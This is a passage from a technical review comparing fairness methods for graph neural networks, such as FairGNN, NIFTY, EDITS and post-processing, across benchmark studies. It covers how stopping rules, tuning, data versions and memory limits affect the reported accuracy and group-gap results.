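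Results on one kind of graph may not hold on another. Across the combinations Sasaki tested, the correlation between accuracy and ΔSP was 0.67 to 0.88 on the three knowledge graphs, so more accurate models usually had larger gaps. On the other six graphs, it was −0.33 to 0.38. A bank that tested only on Pokec might conclude that improving fairness doesn't reduce accuracy.

The bank should therefore include a graph that resembles its own in the comparison and train an MLP on every graph. If the GNN is no more accurate than the MLP, the simplest fair model may be one that ignores the edges.

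### Stop and select every model by the same rule

A GNN changes throughout training, so researchers have to choose which epoch's version to keep. Qian and colleagues found that the original NIFTY experiments chose the epoch with the lowest validation loss for NIFTY but the one with the highest validation AUC for FairGNN. They tested three selection rules for NIFTY on the German dataset.

| Version kept | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
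|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps above preset accuracy and AUC | 69.2 | 81.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 80.3 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6 | 68.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

The first two rules gave the same accuracy, but one gap was three times the other.

Qian and colleagues propose a common rule for choosing which epoch to keep. Among the epochs in which accuracy, AUC and F1 all reach at least 90 to 95 per cent of their highest validation values, it selects the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. As printed, the algorithm always lowers the threshold to 90 per cent, so that is the actual minimum. The minimum is also lower for less accurate methods, because it is based on each method's own best scores. Basing it on the untreated model's scores would set the same minimum for every method.

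Other studies use rules that favour accuracy or fairness to different degrees. Dong and colleagues chose settings by the lowest validation loss. For a method with a simple fairness penalty, this tends to favour the smallest penalty weight, whether or not the loss includes the penalty. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method favours fairness. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues capped the statistical parity gap at 20 per cent in their search, and some competing methods that had been more accurate without this limit did badly under it.

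### How much the stopping rule and backbone matter

Sasaki measured these effects by combining eight methods (one of them no treatment), four backbones and three stopping rules on nine graphs. The rules kept the version with the best accuracy, the best F1 score, or the highest value of

(accuracy + F1) − ½(ΔSP + ΔEO)

The table shows the percentage of the variation in each gap that Sasaki attributes to each choice.

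| Graphs | Gap | Method | Backbone | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and Recidivism | ΔSP | 55.1 | 6.5 | 38.4 |
| Credit and Recidivism | ΔEO | 12.3 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
| Pokec | ΔSP | 84.4 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
| Pokec | ΔEO | 69.1 | 1.1 | 29.7 |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔSP | 48.5 | 4.0 | 47.4 |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔEO | 48.3 | 2.3 | 49.5 |

These percentages are Shapley shares, which divide the explained variation among the factors. Suppose the method alone explains 30 per cent of the variation in ΔSP, the stopping rule alone explains 25 per cent, and the two together explain 60 per cent. The method adds 30 points if it is added first and 60 − 25 = 35 if it is added second, an average of 32.5. The stopping rule adds 25 or 30, an average of 27.5. Their shares of the 60 points are therefore 54 and 46 per cent. With three factors, the calculation averages over all six possible orders.

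On the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule mattered nearly as much for ΔSP as the choice of fairness method. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, so they don't show how much variation the three choices leave unexplained. A large share also doesn't prove that the ranking of methods changes, since a stopping rule could widen every method's gap equally.

The ranking did change on DBpedia. With a GCN and the accuracy rule, FairSIN had the largest ΔSP of any method that finished, at 18.0 points. With the combined rule and H2GCN, a backbone designed for graphs with low homophily, it had the smallest, at 0.2 points. Both the backbone and the rule changed, but the backbone's small share suggests that the rule had more influence.

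However, FairSIN's accuracy also fell, from 60.0 to 52.5 per cent. A model with 52.5 per cent accuracy that labels everyone positive has an F1 score of 68.9. FairSIN's was 68.6, so it probably gave almost everyone the same prediction. (Sasaki's tables appear to swap the F1 and AUC rows, which is corrected here.) By the formula above, the model with 52.5 per cent accuracy scores 121, while the one with 60.0 per cent scores 105. A stopping rule that includes fairness can therefore select a collapsed model unless the rule also sets a minimum performance level.

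The backbone had little effect on ΔSP but explained 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy on Credit and Recidivism. It can also rule out a method. For example, FairGB doesn't work with H2GCN because H2GCN needs a constant number of nodes during training. The bank should therefore run the comparison with the backbone it plans to use.

### Tune the untreated model as hard as the others

A new method has an unfair advantage if its authors tune it carefully but run the competing methods with standard settings. *FairGSE* tuned its two loss weights but ran the other methods with their authors' recommended settings, which may not suit the new test.

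Even when every method is tuned, the search can be more thorough for some than for others. Sasaki's lists of possible values give 1,152 combinations for the untreated model, 40 for FairGB and 844,800 for FairGNN. A search could cover all of FairGB's combinations but only a tiny fraction of FairGNN's. BIND was too slow to tune, so it ran with its published settings.

Trying more settings also raises the chance that one will do well on the validation set by luck. If random variation in the validation gap has a standard deviation of one point, the best of five equally good settings will look about 1.2 points better than average, and the best of 50 about 2.2 points better. This advantage disappears on the test set, as long as nobody used the test results to choose the settings.

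It is reasonable to give every method the same number of runs, including the untreated model and the MLP. The comparison should also include a version of the untreated model with a separate cut-off for each group, because Cruz and Hardt found this hard to beat on tabular data.

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) gives another reason to vary the settings. It retested seven bias-mitigation methods on seven tabular datasets, varying the batch size, learning rate and architecture. It argues that using a single standard setting, or averaging over datasets, hides trends that appear when each setting and dataset is examined separately.

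### Repeat over seeds and splits

Dong and colleagues averaged over three runs, Qian and colleagues and Sasaki both over five, and Kariotakis and Konar over 20. If ΔSP has a standard deviation of three points between runs, as is common for adversarial methods, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 2.4 points with three runs each, 1.9 with five and 0.9 with 20. With five runs, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

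Qian and colleagues' paper illustrates the danger by giving two different results for what seems to be the same test. Under the lowest-validation-loss rule, NIFTY has a ΔSP of 8.2 on German in the table above but 1.1 in their appendix. The lower figure would make that rule the best of the three instead of the worst. Neither table includes a measure of spread.

Each run should use new training, validation and test sets as well as a new random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. If only the seed changes and the test set contains 104 qualified people from one group, an unusual sample shifts every result in the same direction, and averaging the runs doesn't remove the error. Drawing new sets shows how much the results vary with the sample. Every method should use the same splits, so that the bank can compare two methods split by split and cancel out the effect of an easy or difficult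 sample.

### Report the whole trade-off, with memory and time

A single result per method is often not enough to show which is better, because one method is fairer and the other more accurate. Cong and colleagues define the better trade-off as being more useful at the same level of fairness, or fairer at the same level of usefulness. To apply this definition, the bank can train each method with several fairness weights, plot accuracy against the gap, and compare the curves above its accuracy floor. If the curves cross, the better method depends on where the floor is set.

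Counting a method's Pareto-optimal results can mislead. A result is Pareto-optimal if no other result is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A collapsed model, which gives everyone the same label, has no fairness gap, so only another model with no gap can beat it. On Wikidata, Sasaki counted 13 Pareto-optimal results for FairDrop, the most of any method. But in both detailed tables, FairDrop's accuracy on Wikidata was slightly lower than labelling everyone a politician would achieve.

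A comparison should report peak GPU memory, peak main memory, preparation time and training time for each point on a curve. It should also report the compute used to search for settings. Testing eight fairness weights with each of ten other settings on five splits takes 400 training runs, so a method that takes one minute longer per run adds nearly seven hours.

### Count the runs that failed

Average ranks can overstate the performance of a method that works only on small graphs. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, EDITS finished on three of seven graphs and ran out of memory on the other four. The table shows average AUC ranks among the nine methods and baselines, calculated from the benchmark results.

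| Average rank for AUC | EDITS | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|
| Only graphs the method finished | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| The three graphs that both finished | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| All seven graphs, with failures in last place | 6.2 | 4.0 |

EDITS appears to beat NIFTY only because the first row leaves out the larger graphs, and NIFTY ranked sixth on one of those. The two methods tied on the three graphs that both finished. Ranking failures last penalizes a method heavily even if the bank wants it for a small graph, so a report should give the ranks on shared graphs and the number of completed runs separately.

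A comparison should also report why a run failed. Kariotakis and Konar use the same dash for runs that exceeded the available memory and runs that took too long. More memory would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

### Check which version of the data a paper used

EDITS ran on Pokec in its original tests but ran out of memory there in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. The original tests used the small Pokec graphs and the benchmark used the large ones, so the results don't conflict. Liu and colleagues and *FairGSE* also list EDITS among the methods they compared on Pokec. Readers need to know how many nodes those graphs had before treating the results as evidence that EDITS scales.

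Graph size doesn't explain every disagreement. Park and Lim used graphs with 67,796 and 66,569 nodes, as did Kariotakis and Konar, and both pairs tested methods that predict how complete a user's profile is. Park and Lim left EDITS out because of GPU memory limits, while Kariotakis and Konar report results for it. Their machine had an 8 GB graphics card but 128 GB of main memory, which might have been enough if they ran EDITS on the main processor. Yet they have no EDITS results for classification on the same graphs. EDITS doesn't use the labels, so a graph it repaired for one task should have worked for the other.

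Kariotakis and Konar list 617,958 edges for large Pokec-z and Park and Lim list 1,303,712, but both counts describe the same graph. The second is exactly twice the first plus the number of nodes, because it counts every edge in both directions and adds an edge from each user to themselves. Sasaki also lists 1,303,712, so a memory estimate that doubles this figure will be too high. With 617,958 edges, users have about 18 neighbours on average, not the 26 implied by Dong and colleagues' count of 882,765. That count may treat each direction of a tie as a separate edge, so that mutual ties are counted twice.

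Studies that use the same nodes can still set different tasks. Kariotakis and Konar use gender as the sensitive attribute on both Pokec graphs, while Park and Lim use region on Pokec-z and gender on Pokec-n. On large Pokec-z, a GCN had an accuracy of 90 per cent in Sasaki's tests but 69 per cent in those by Qian and colleagues, so the labels probably differ. A GCN would predict a user's region with about 90 per cent accuracy, which fits the earlier suspicion that region and label were swapped in Sasaki's data.

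Credit varies even more. It has 30,000 people in every paper, but Kariotakis and Konar list 150,000 edges (about 10 neighbours per person), while Qian and colleagues list 1,421,858 (about 95). The edges come from a similarity rule, so changing the rule produces a different graph with the same name.

### What a report must state

- The fairness measure, the accuracy floor, and the accuracy of predicting the most common label for everyone.
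- For each graph, the number of nodes, edges and features, how the authors counted and created the edges, the label, the sensitive attribute, and the number of test nodes in each combination of group and label.
- The backbone, the stopping rule, and the settings and number of runs that each method received, including the untreated model and the MLP.
- The number of seeds and splits, with the standard deviation of every result.
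- The full trade-off curve, with each group's rate of positive predictions.
- The hardware, peak memory and total time, including preparation and tuning.
- Every run that failed, and whether it ran out of memory, ran out of time or was incompatible with the backbone.

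## What the head-to-head tests found

Four studies compare several fairness methods under shared conditions. Only the two that stop at smaller graphs include post-processing.

| Study | Hardware | Graphs | People per graph | Families tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant and Castillo, 2023 | V100 GPU, 100 GB of main memory | 4 | 1,000 to 67,000 | all three |
| Dong and colleagues, 2024 | A100 or A6000 GPU | 7 | 1,000 to 129,726 | pre- and in-processing |
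| Sasaki, October 2025 | 48 GB GPU | 9 | 6,185 to 1,108,347 | pre- and in-processing |
| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, June 2026 | 16 GB T4 GPU | 5 | 403 to 7,659 | all three |

### Memory failures between 39,000 and 130,000 people

Dong and colleagues released their benchmark as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at the KDD conference in 2025. They report using a single A100 in the main text but an A6000 with 48 GB in the appendix, so the exact memory limit behind each failure is uncertain. The table shows AUC, then ΔSP, for the four largest graphs.

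| Method | Large Pokec-z | Large Pokec-n | AMiner-S | AMiner-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GCN | 64.2 / 10.4 | 67.1 / 14.7 | 82.0 / 7.3 | 86.8 / 6.8 |
| NIFTY | 62.6 / 2.5 | 66.8 / 2.4 | 79.3 / 3.3 | 86.6 / 5.9 |
| FairGNN | 69.5 / 2.1 | 68.5 / 8.1 | 86.2 / 5.4 | out of memory |
| FairVGNN | 71.2 / 6.3 | 70.1 / 5.3 | out of memory | out of memory |
| EDITS | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
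| FairEdit | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| FairWalk | 64.9 / 0.6 | 61.5 / 0.3 | 65.4 / 3.1 | 88.7 / 4.3 |
| CrossWalk | 59.0 / 1.8 | 63.0 / 0.2 | 64.4 / 3.6 | 89.7 / 5.6 |

The five methods that work with a GNN completed 24 of the 35 method-graph combinations across all seven graphs. All 24 had a smaller ΔSP than the untreated GCN. On the large Pokec-z graph, FairGNN and FairVGNN also had a higher AUC than the untreated GCN.

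FairVGNN failed on AMiner-S but finished on large Pokec-z, which has more people and far more edges, so the number of people doesn't fully explain the failures. The likely reason is that AMiner-S has 5,694 features per person, compared with 276 in Pokec-z. One copy of the AMiner-S features takes 0.9 GB, twelve times as much as on Pokec-z, and FairVGNN processes several masked copies.

The same feature count may explain why EDITS failed on AMiner-S even though Merchant and Castillo ran it to completion on Penn94, which has slightly more people.

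FairGNN's failure on AMiner-L may come from the code. Sasaki trained FairGNN with 34 GB of GPU memory on Wikidata, which has more than eight times as many people as AMiner-L. FairGNN's design doesn't need a dense matrix, but code that built one anyway would need 67 GB on AMiner-L and only 18 GB on large Pokec-z.

FairWalk and CrossWalk never ran out of memory. Both learn from random walks along the graph's edges, as DeepWalk does, and ignore node features. FairWalk balances how often a walk steps to each group, while CrossWalk steers walks across group boundaries. They had the best average ranks for ΔSP and ΔEO, but their AUC on German and Credit was only 51 to 56, close to the 50 expected from random guessing. On AMiner-L, both were fairer than the GCN and had a higher AUC.

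Dong and colleagues plot running times instead of listing them. On Credit, EDITS was the slowest of the group-fairness methods. FairWalk and CrossWalk took longer than most of the GNN methods, but only slightly longer than plain DeepWalk.

### FairGB and BIND on larger graphs

Sasaki tested newer methods and larger graphs. FairGB ran out of memory on the five largest of the nine graphs, and its memory use on the other four suggests why.

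| Graph | Untreated GCN | FairGB | One dense matrix | Extra memory, in dense matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Pokec-n | 0.4 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.15 GB | 4.2 |
| Small Pokec-z | 0.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.23 GB | 4.3 |
| Recidivism | 2.6 GB | 10.4 GB | 1.4 GB | 5.5 |
| Credit | 1.5 GB | 19.8 GB | 3.6 GB | 5.1 |

FairGB's extra memory equals four to six dense matrices on every graph. At that rate, it would need another 77 to 100 GB on large Pokec-z, more than the card's 48 GB. Judging by the method's equations, a table with one row per training example might be enough. That table would take 1.1 GB on large Pokec-z, and even nine copies would have fit. The program therefore probably stores entries for every pair of people. A sparse version might run on the larger graphs.

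BIND finished within 24 hours only on the two small Pokec graphs, where it widened the gap. With a GCN, ΔSP rose from 7.9 to 14.8 points on Pokec-n and from 7.1 to 11.0 on Pokec-z. BIND had narrowed the gap on both graphs in its original tests, but those tests may have used the test set to choose the deletions, and Sasaki did not tune BIND.

The backbone can affect memory use more than the fairness method does. Without a fairness method, GCN used 5.2 GB on large Pokec-z and H2GCN used 15.8 GB. Adding NIFTY to GCN took only 0.8 GB more. NIFTY with H2GCN ran out of memory on Wikidata.

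### Accuracy and fairness on the knowledge graphs

The next table gives accuracy and ΔSP for a GCN in Sasaki's tests, with training stopped at the best accuracy.

| Method | YAGO | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 69.9 / 24.4 | 54.9 / 10.0 | 67.1 / 2.0 |
| Undersampling | 69.5 / 23.6 | 56.7 / 11.9 | 72.2 / 19.5 |
| FairDrop | 61.6 / 12.5 | 56.0 / 7.1 | 66.7 / 2.0 |
| FairGNN | 66.5 / 18.8 | 56.7 / 13.9 | 66.5 / 0.2 |
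| NIFTY | 71.3 / 23.1 | 59.1 / 14.7 | 67.8 / 5.4 |
| FairSIN | 71.1 / 22.1 | 60.0 / 18.0 | 73.0 / 21.1 |

On YAGO, FairGNN lost about three points of accuracy, compared with eight for FairDrop, but it narrowed the gap by less than six points, compared with about twelve for FairDrop.

FairSIN appears to have failed on Wikidata, where ΔSP rose from 2.0 to 21.1 points. As with undersampling on this graph, part of the increase probably comes from a more accurate model learning the real difference between men and women. But that can't explain the whole increase, because ΔEO, which counts only actual politicians, also rose, from 0.8 to 13.7 points. This means the model recognised politicians of one gender more reliably than those of the other.

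With a GCN, the fairness methods lowered ΔSP in only 21 of the 51 combinations of method and graph that finished running, across all nine graphs. Pre-processing lowered it in 11 of 20 combinations and in-processing in 10 of 31. Many of the changes were small in either direction. Results were similar with H2GCN and a stopping rule that also rewards small gaps, where ΔSP fell in 23 of 46 combinations.

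Sasaki concludes that pre-processing often improved fairness while in-processing improved accuracy. FairGNN is an exception, an in-processing method whose average ranks were better for fairness than for accuracy.

### All three families on the same graphs

Merchant and Castillo trained each model for a fixed number of epochs and averaged the results over five runs. Here are their results on the German dataset, with AUC (multiplied by 100) first and ΔSP second.

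| Method | Family | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | none | 68.7 / 5.2 | 68.8 / 4.5 | 70.9 / 8.6 |
| Sensitive column deleted | pre | 68.8 / 2.9 | 68.5 / 5.0 | 70.7 / 1.5 |
| EDITS | pre | 69.5 / 3.6 | 69.1 / 4.6 | 67.5 / 5.6 |
| PFR, features only | pre | 69.8 / 4.2 | 70.8 / 3.1 | 61.9 / 1.2 |
| PFR, edges only | pre | 64.3 / 2.1 | 66.5 / 2.9 | 66.4 / 2.7 |
| PFR-AX, both | pre | 63.8 / 3.9 | 70.8 / 2.8 | 59.0 / 2.6 |
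| NIFTY | in | 65.8 / 2.2 | 65.3 / 4.0 | 65.4 / 2.1 |
| PostProcess, light | post | 68.2 / 3.3 | 68.5 / 2.9 | 69.6 / 6.1 |
| PostProcess, full | post | 67.0 / 1.1 | 68.0 / 1.0 | 68.0 / 2.9 |

Full PostProcess had the smallest gap with GCN and GraphSAGE and lost less than two points of AUC. With GIN, deleting the sensitive column was the best compromise, closing most of the gap with almost no loss of AUC. PostProcess raised ΔEO from 1.3 to 3.7 points with GCN but lowered it from 4.0 to 1.5 with GraphSAGE.

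These figures also show errors in the two headline claims for German. With GIN, PFR-AX did cut ΔSP by 70 per cent, but AUC fell by 17 per cent, not by less than 5 per cent as claimed. Only the full version of PostProcess came close to the 80 per cent reduction credited to the light version, and it lowered AUC by 1 to 2.5 per cent.

The German test set has only 200 people, so one changed prediction moves the smaller group's approval rate by at least a percentage point. Differences of a point or two in the table are therefore weak evidence, even when averaged.

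On the large Pokec-z dataset, no method could reduce the gap by much, because it was only 0.5 points with an untreated GCN. The features-only version of PFR reduced it to 0.2, but AUC fell from 70.1 to 61.6. Deleting the sensitive column reduced the gap to 0.4 and left AUC unchanged.

Which family of methods had the smallest ΔSP depended on the graph. NIFTY, an in-processing method, had the smallest gap on Penn94 with all three backbones, and some form of pre-processing did on Pokec-z. On German and Credit, PostProcess had the smallest gap in four of six cases, and PFR, a pre-processing method, did in the other two. Pre-processing had more chances to come first because the study included five versions of it and only one in-processing method.

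### Methods that ignore the edges

Of the four, only Pérez-Peralta and colleagues include fairness methods made for ordinary tables. These methods use each person's features but not the edges. The five graphs are German, NBA, the two small Pokec graphs and COMPAS. COMPAS describes 6,172 offenders, with race as the sensitive attribute and reoffending within two years as the label. Its edges join people with similar records. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

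| Method | Family | Uses edges | Average over five graphs | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | none | yes | 66.4 / 8.6 | 65.9 / 30.0 |
| Undersampling | pre | yes | 66.8 / 3.7 | 65.2 / 9.8 |
| FairDrop | pre | yes | 68.3 / 9.1 | 66.0 / 30.0 |
| FairGNN | in | yes | 68.0 / 5.2 | 66.9 / 13.0 |
| NIFTY | in | yes | 59.9 / 10.1 | 51.6 / 39.6 |
| FairSIN | in | yes | 66.5 / 8.5 | 64.7 / 32.8 |
| Fair Spectral Filter | in | yes | 70.2 / 6.0 | 66.2 / 14.7 |
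| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | none | no | 70.0 / 9.2 | 63.6 / 20.3 |
| Reweighting | pre | no | 70.3 / 5.2 | 69.0 / 11.3 |
| Adversarial network | in | no | 67.3 / 12.6 | 66.8 / 19.2 |
| Reject option | post | no | 71.4 / 8.9 | 70.1 / 14.6 |

The table follows the paper in calling reweighting pre-processing. The row for Fair Spectral Filter is the simplest of the three versions tested.

To combine accuracy and fairness, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measure how far each result is from perfect accuracy with no gap:

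distance = √( (100 − accuracy)² + ΔSP² )

The paper's text says that Fair Spectral Filter did best on this measure, but its table puts reweighting first with 30.5, followed by reject option with 30.6 and Fair Spectral Filter with 30.7. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since the standard deviations are about two to five. The text also ranks the paper's own methods in the top three places for ΔSP, but undersampling had the smallest average gap.

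The averages over five graphs are misleading because they include collapsed models. On the German graph, FairDrop, FairGNN and NIFTY had an accuracy of 71.2 per cent and a ΔSP of exactly zero, as they would if they classified every client as a good risk. On the NBA graph, the GCN and FairSIN found no positive cases.

COMPAS is more informative because the untreated GCN had a large gap there. Undersampling and FairGNN cut the gap by more than half with little change in accuracy. FairDrop had no effect, and FairSIN and NIFTY widened it. Reweighting and reject option were more accurate than every graph method in the table, which suggests that these artificial edges add little. The result may not extend to real networks, but XGBoost was also more accurate than the GCN on both small Pokec graphs, where the edges are real friendships.

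Reject option narrowed the average gap only slightly compared with XGBoost, probably because the tuning did not reward narrowing a gap that was already below the 20-point cap. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far separate cut-offs could narrow the gap.

### Memory and time by family

The next table lists the GPU memory and time that graph methods need. The memory figures come from Sasaki. Times on large Pokec-z come from Merchant and Castillo, except BIND's, which is also from Sasaki, and times on small Pokec-n come from Pérez-Peralta and colleagues. A dash means the study did not test the method or gives no number for it.

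| Family | Method | Graphs on which it ran out of memory | GPU memory, large Pokec-z | Time, large Pokec-z | Time, small Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untreated GNN | none | 5.2 GB | under 5 min | 1.4 s |
| Pre | Undersampling | none | – | – | 1.0 s |
| Pre | FairDrop | none | – | – | 6.6 s |
| Pre | PFR | none | – | 47 min | – |
| Pre | BIND | none | – | over 24 hours | – |
| Pre | EDITS | large Pokec, AMiner | – | out of memory | – |
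| Pre | FairEdit | large Pokec, AMiner | – | – | – |
| In | NIFTY | Wikidata, only with H2GCN | 6.0 GB | 22 min | 3.6 s |
| In | FairGNN | AMiner-L | 4.9 GB | – | 10.9 s |
| In | FairSIN | none | 5.1 GB | – | 31.6 s |
| In | FairVGNN | AMiner-S, AMiner-L | – | – | – |
| In | FairGB | large Pokec, YAGO, DBpedia, Wikidata | out of memory | – | – |
| Post | PostProcess | none | – | almost none | – |

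The two time columns aren't comparable, because the studies used different hardware and numbers of epochs. Tuning also affects the results within each column. FairDrop's 6.6 seconds is close to the 6.8 seconds of an untreated GAT, so its tuned backbone was probably GAT. FairGNN and FairSIN used slightly less memory than the untreated GCN, probably because their tuned versions had narrower layers.

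Whether a method is pre-processing or in-processing doesn't reliably predict its running time. Pre-processing includes both the fastest and the slowest methods. Undersampling took about a second on small Pokec-n, whereas BIND didn't finish in a day on seven of Sasaki's nine graphs. Among in-processing methods, FairSIN took 22 times as long as the GCN on small Pokec-n, and NIFTY took 2.5 times as long.

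### Differences within and between families

The same is mostly true of fairness. The table shows the smallest and largest ΔSP in each family for a GCN in Sasaki's tests, excluding failed runs.

| Graph | Pre-processing | In-processing | Difference between family averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1.4 to 2.2 | 3.9 to 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Recidivism | 7.6 to 9.9 | 7.3 to 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Small Pokec-n | 3.7 to 14.8 | 4.5 to 10.0 | 0.8 |
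| Small Pokec-z | 1.8 to 11.0 | 3.0 to 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Large Pokec-n | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.9 to 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Large Pokec-z | 4.4 to 9.8 | 6.2 to 6.7 | 0.6 |
| YAGO | 12.5 to 23.6 | 18.8 to 23.1 | 3.2 |
| DBpedia | 7.1 to 11.9 | 13.9 to 18.0 | 6.0 |
| Wikidata | 2.0 to 19.5 | 0.2 to 21.1 | 1.9 |

On seven of the nine graphs, the methods within at least one family differed more from each other than the family averages did. On the other two, Credit and DBpedia, every pre-processing method had a smaller gap than every in-processing method. The same was true on large Pokec-n, but the margin was only a tenth of a point.

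A method's family can be a poor guide to its results. On Wikidata, FairSIN and undersampling belong to different families but had similar accuracy, and both had fairness gaps of about 20 points. FairGNN and FairSIN are both in-processing methods, yet their gaps differed by 21 points. On COMPAS, gaps also varied widely among the established in-processing methods for graphs, from 13 to 40 points.

### Where the studies agree

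The studies agree more about memory than about fairness. EDITS ran out of memory in both studies that tried it on the large Pokec-z graph, while NIFTY with a GCN finished on every graph in all four studies. Simple rules did well wherever a study included them. Undersampling had the smallest average gap in Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' comparison, and deleting the sensitive column often matched slower methods in Merchant and Castillo's. Dong and colleagues' benchmark lists neither rule among its methods.

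The fairness results conflict even for the same method on a graph of the same name. The table gives ΔSP with a GCN.

| Graph | Study | Untreated | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Dong and colleagues | 20.6 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Credit | Sasaki | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Credit | Merchant and Castillo | 2.5 | – | 3.6 |
| Recidivism | Dong and colleagues | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Recidivism | Sasaki | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
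| Large Pokec-z | Dong and colleagues | 10.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Large Pokec-z | Sasaki | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Large Pokec-z | Merchant and Castillo | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in their untreated models. On Credit, the untreated model's gap ranges from 2.5 to 20.6 points, so a method that leaves a gap of four points looks excellent in one study and harmful in another. The differences in edges, labels and stopping rules described earlier add to the disagreement. A bank can't apply a published percentage reduction to its own graph without first measuring its untreated model's gap.

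### The missing test of post-processing

Post-processing takes the least compute of the three families but has the least evidence, because the two largest benchmarks left it out. On GNN predictions, these four studies tested only PostProcess, not separate cut-offs. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested reject option, which does use cut-offs, but on a model that doesn't use the graph's edges.

Adding a separate cut-off for each group to either benchmark would take little work, because the trained models already produce the scores. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, FairVGNN had the highest AUC on large Pokec-z but a gap of 6.3 points. Separate cut-offs could close most of that gap. The result might be better than FairGNN's AUC of 69.5 and gap of 2.1 points, but none of the four studies tried this.
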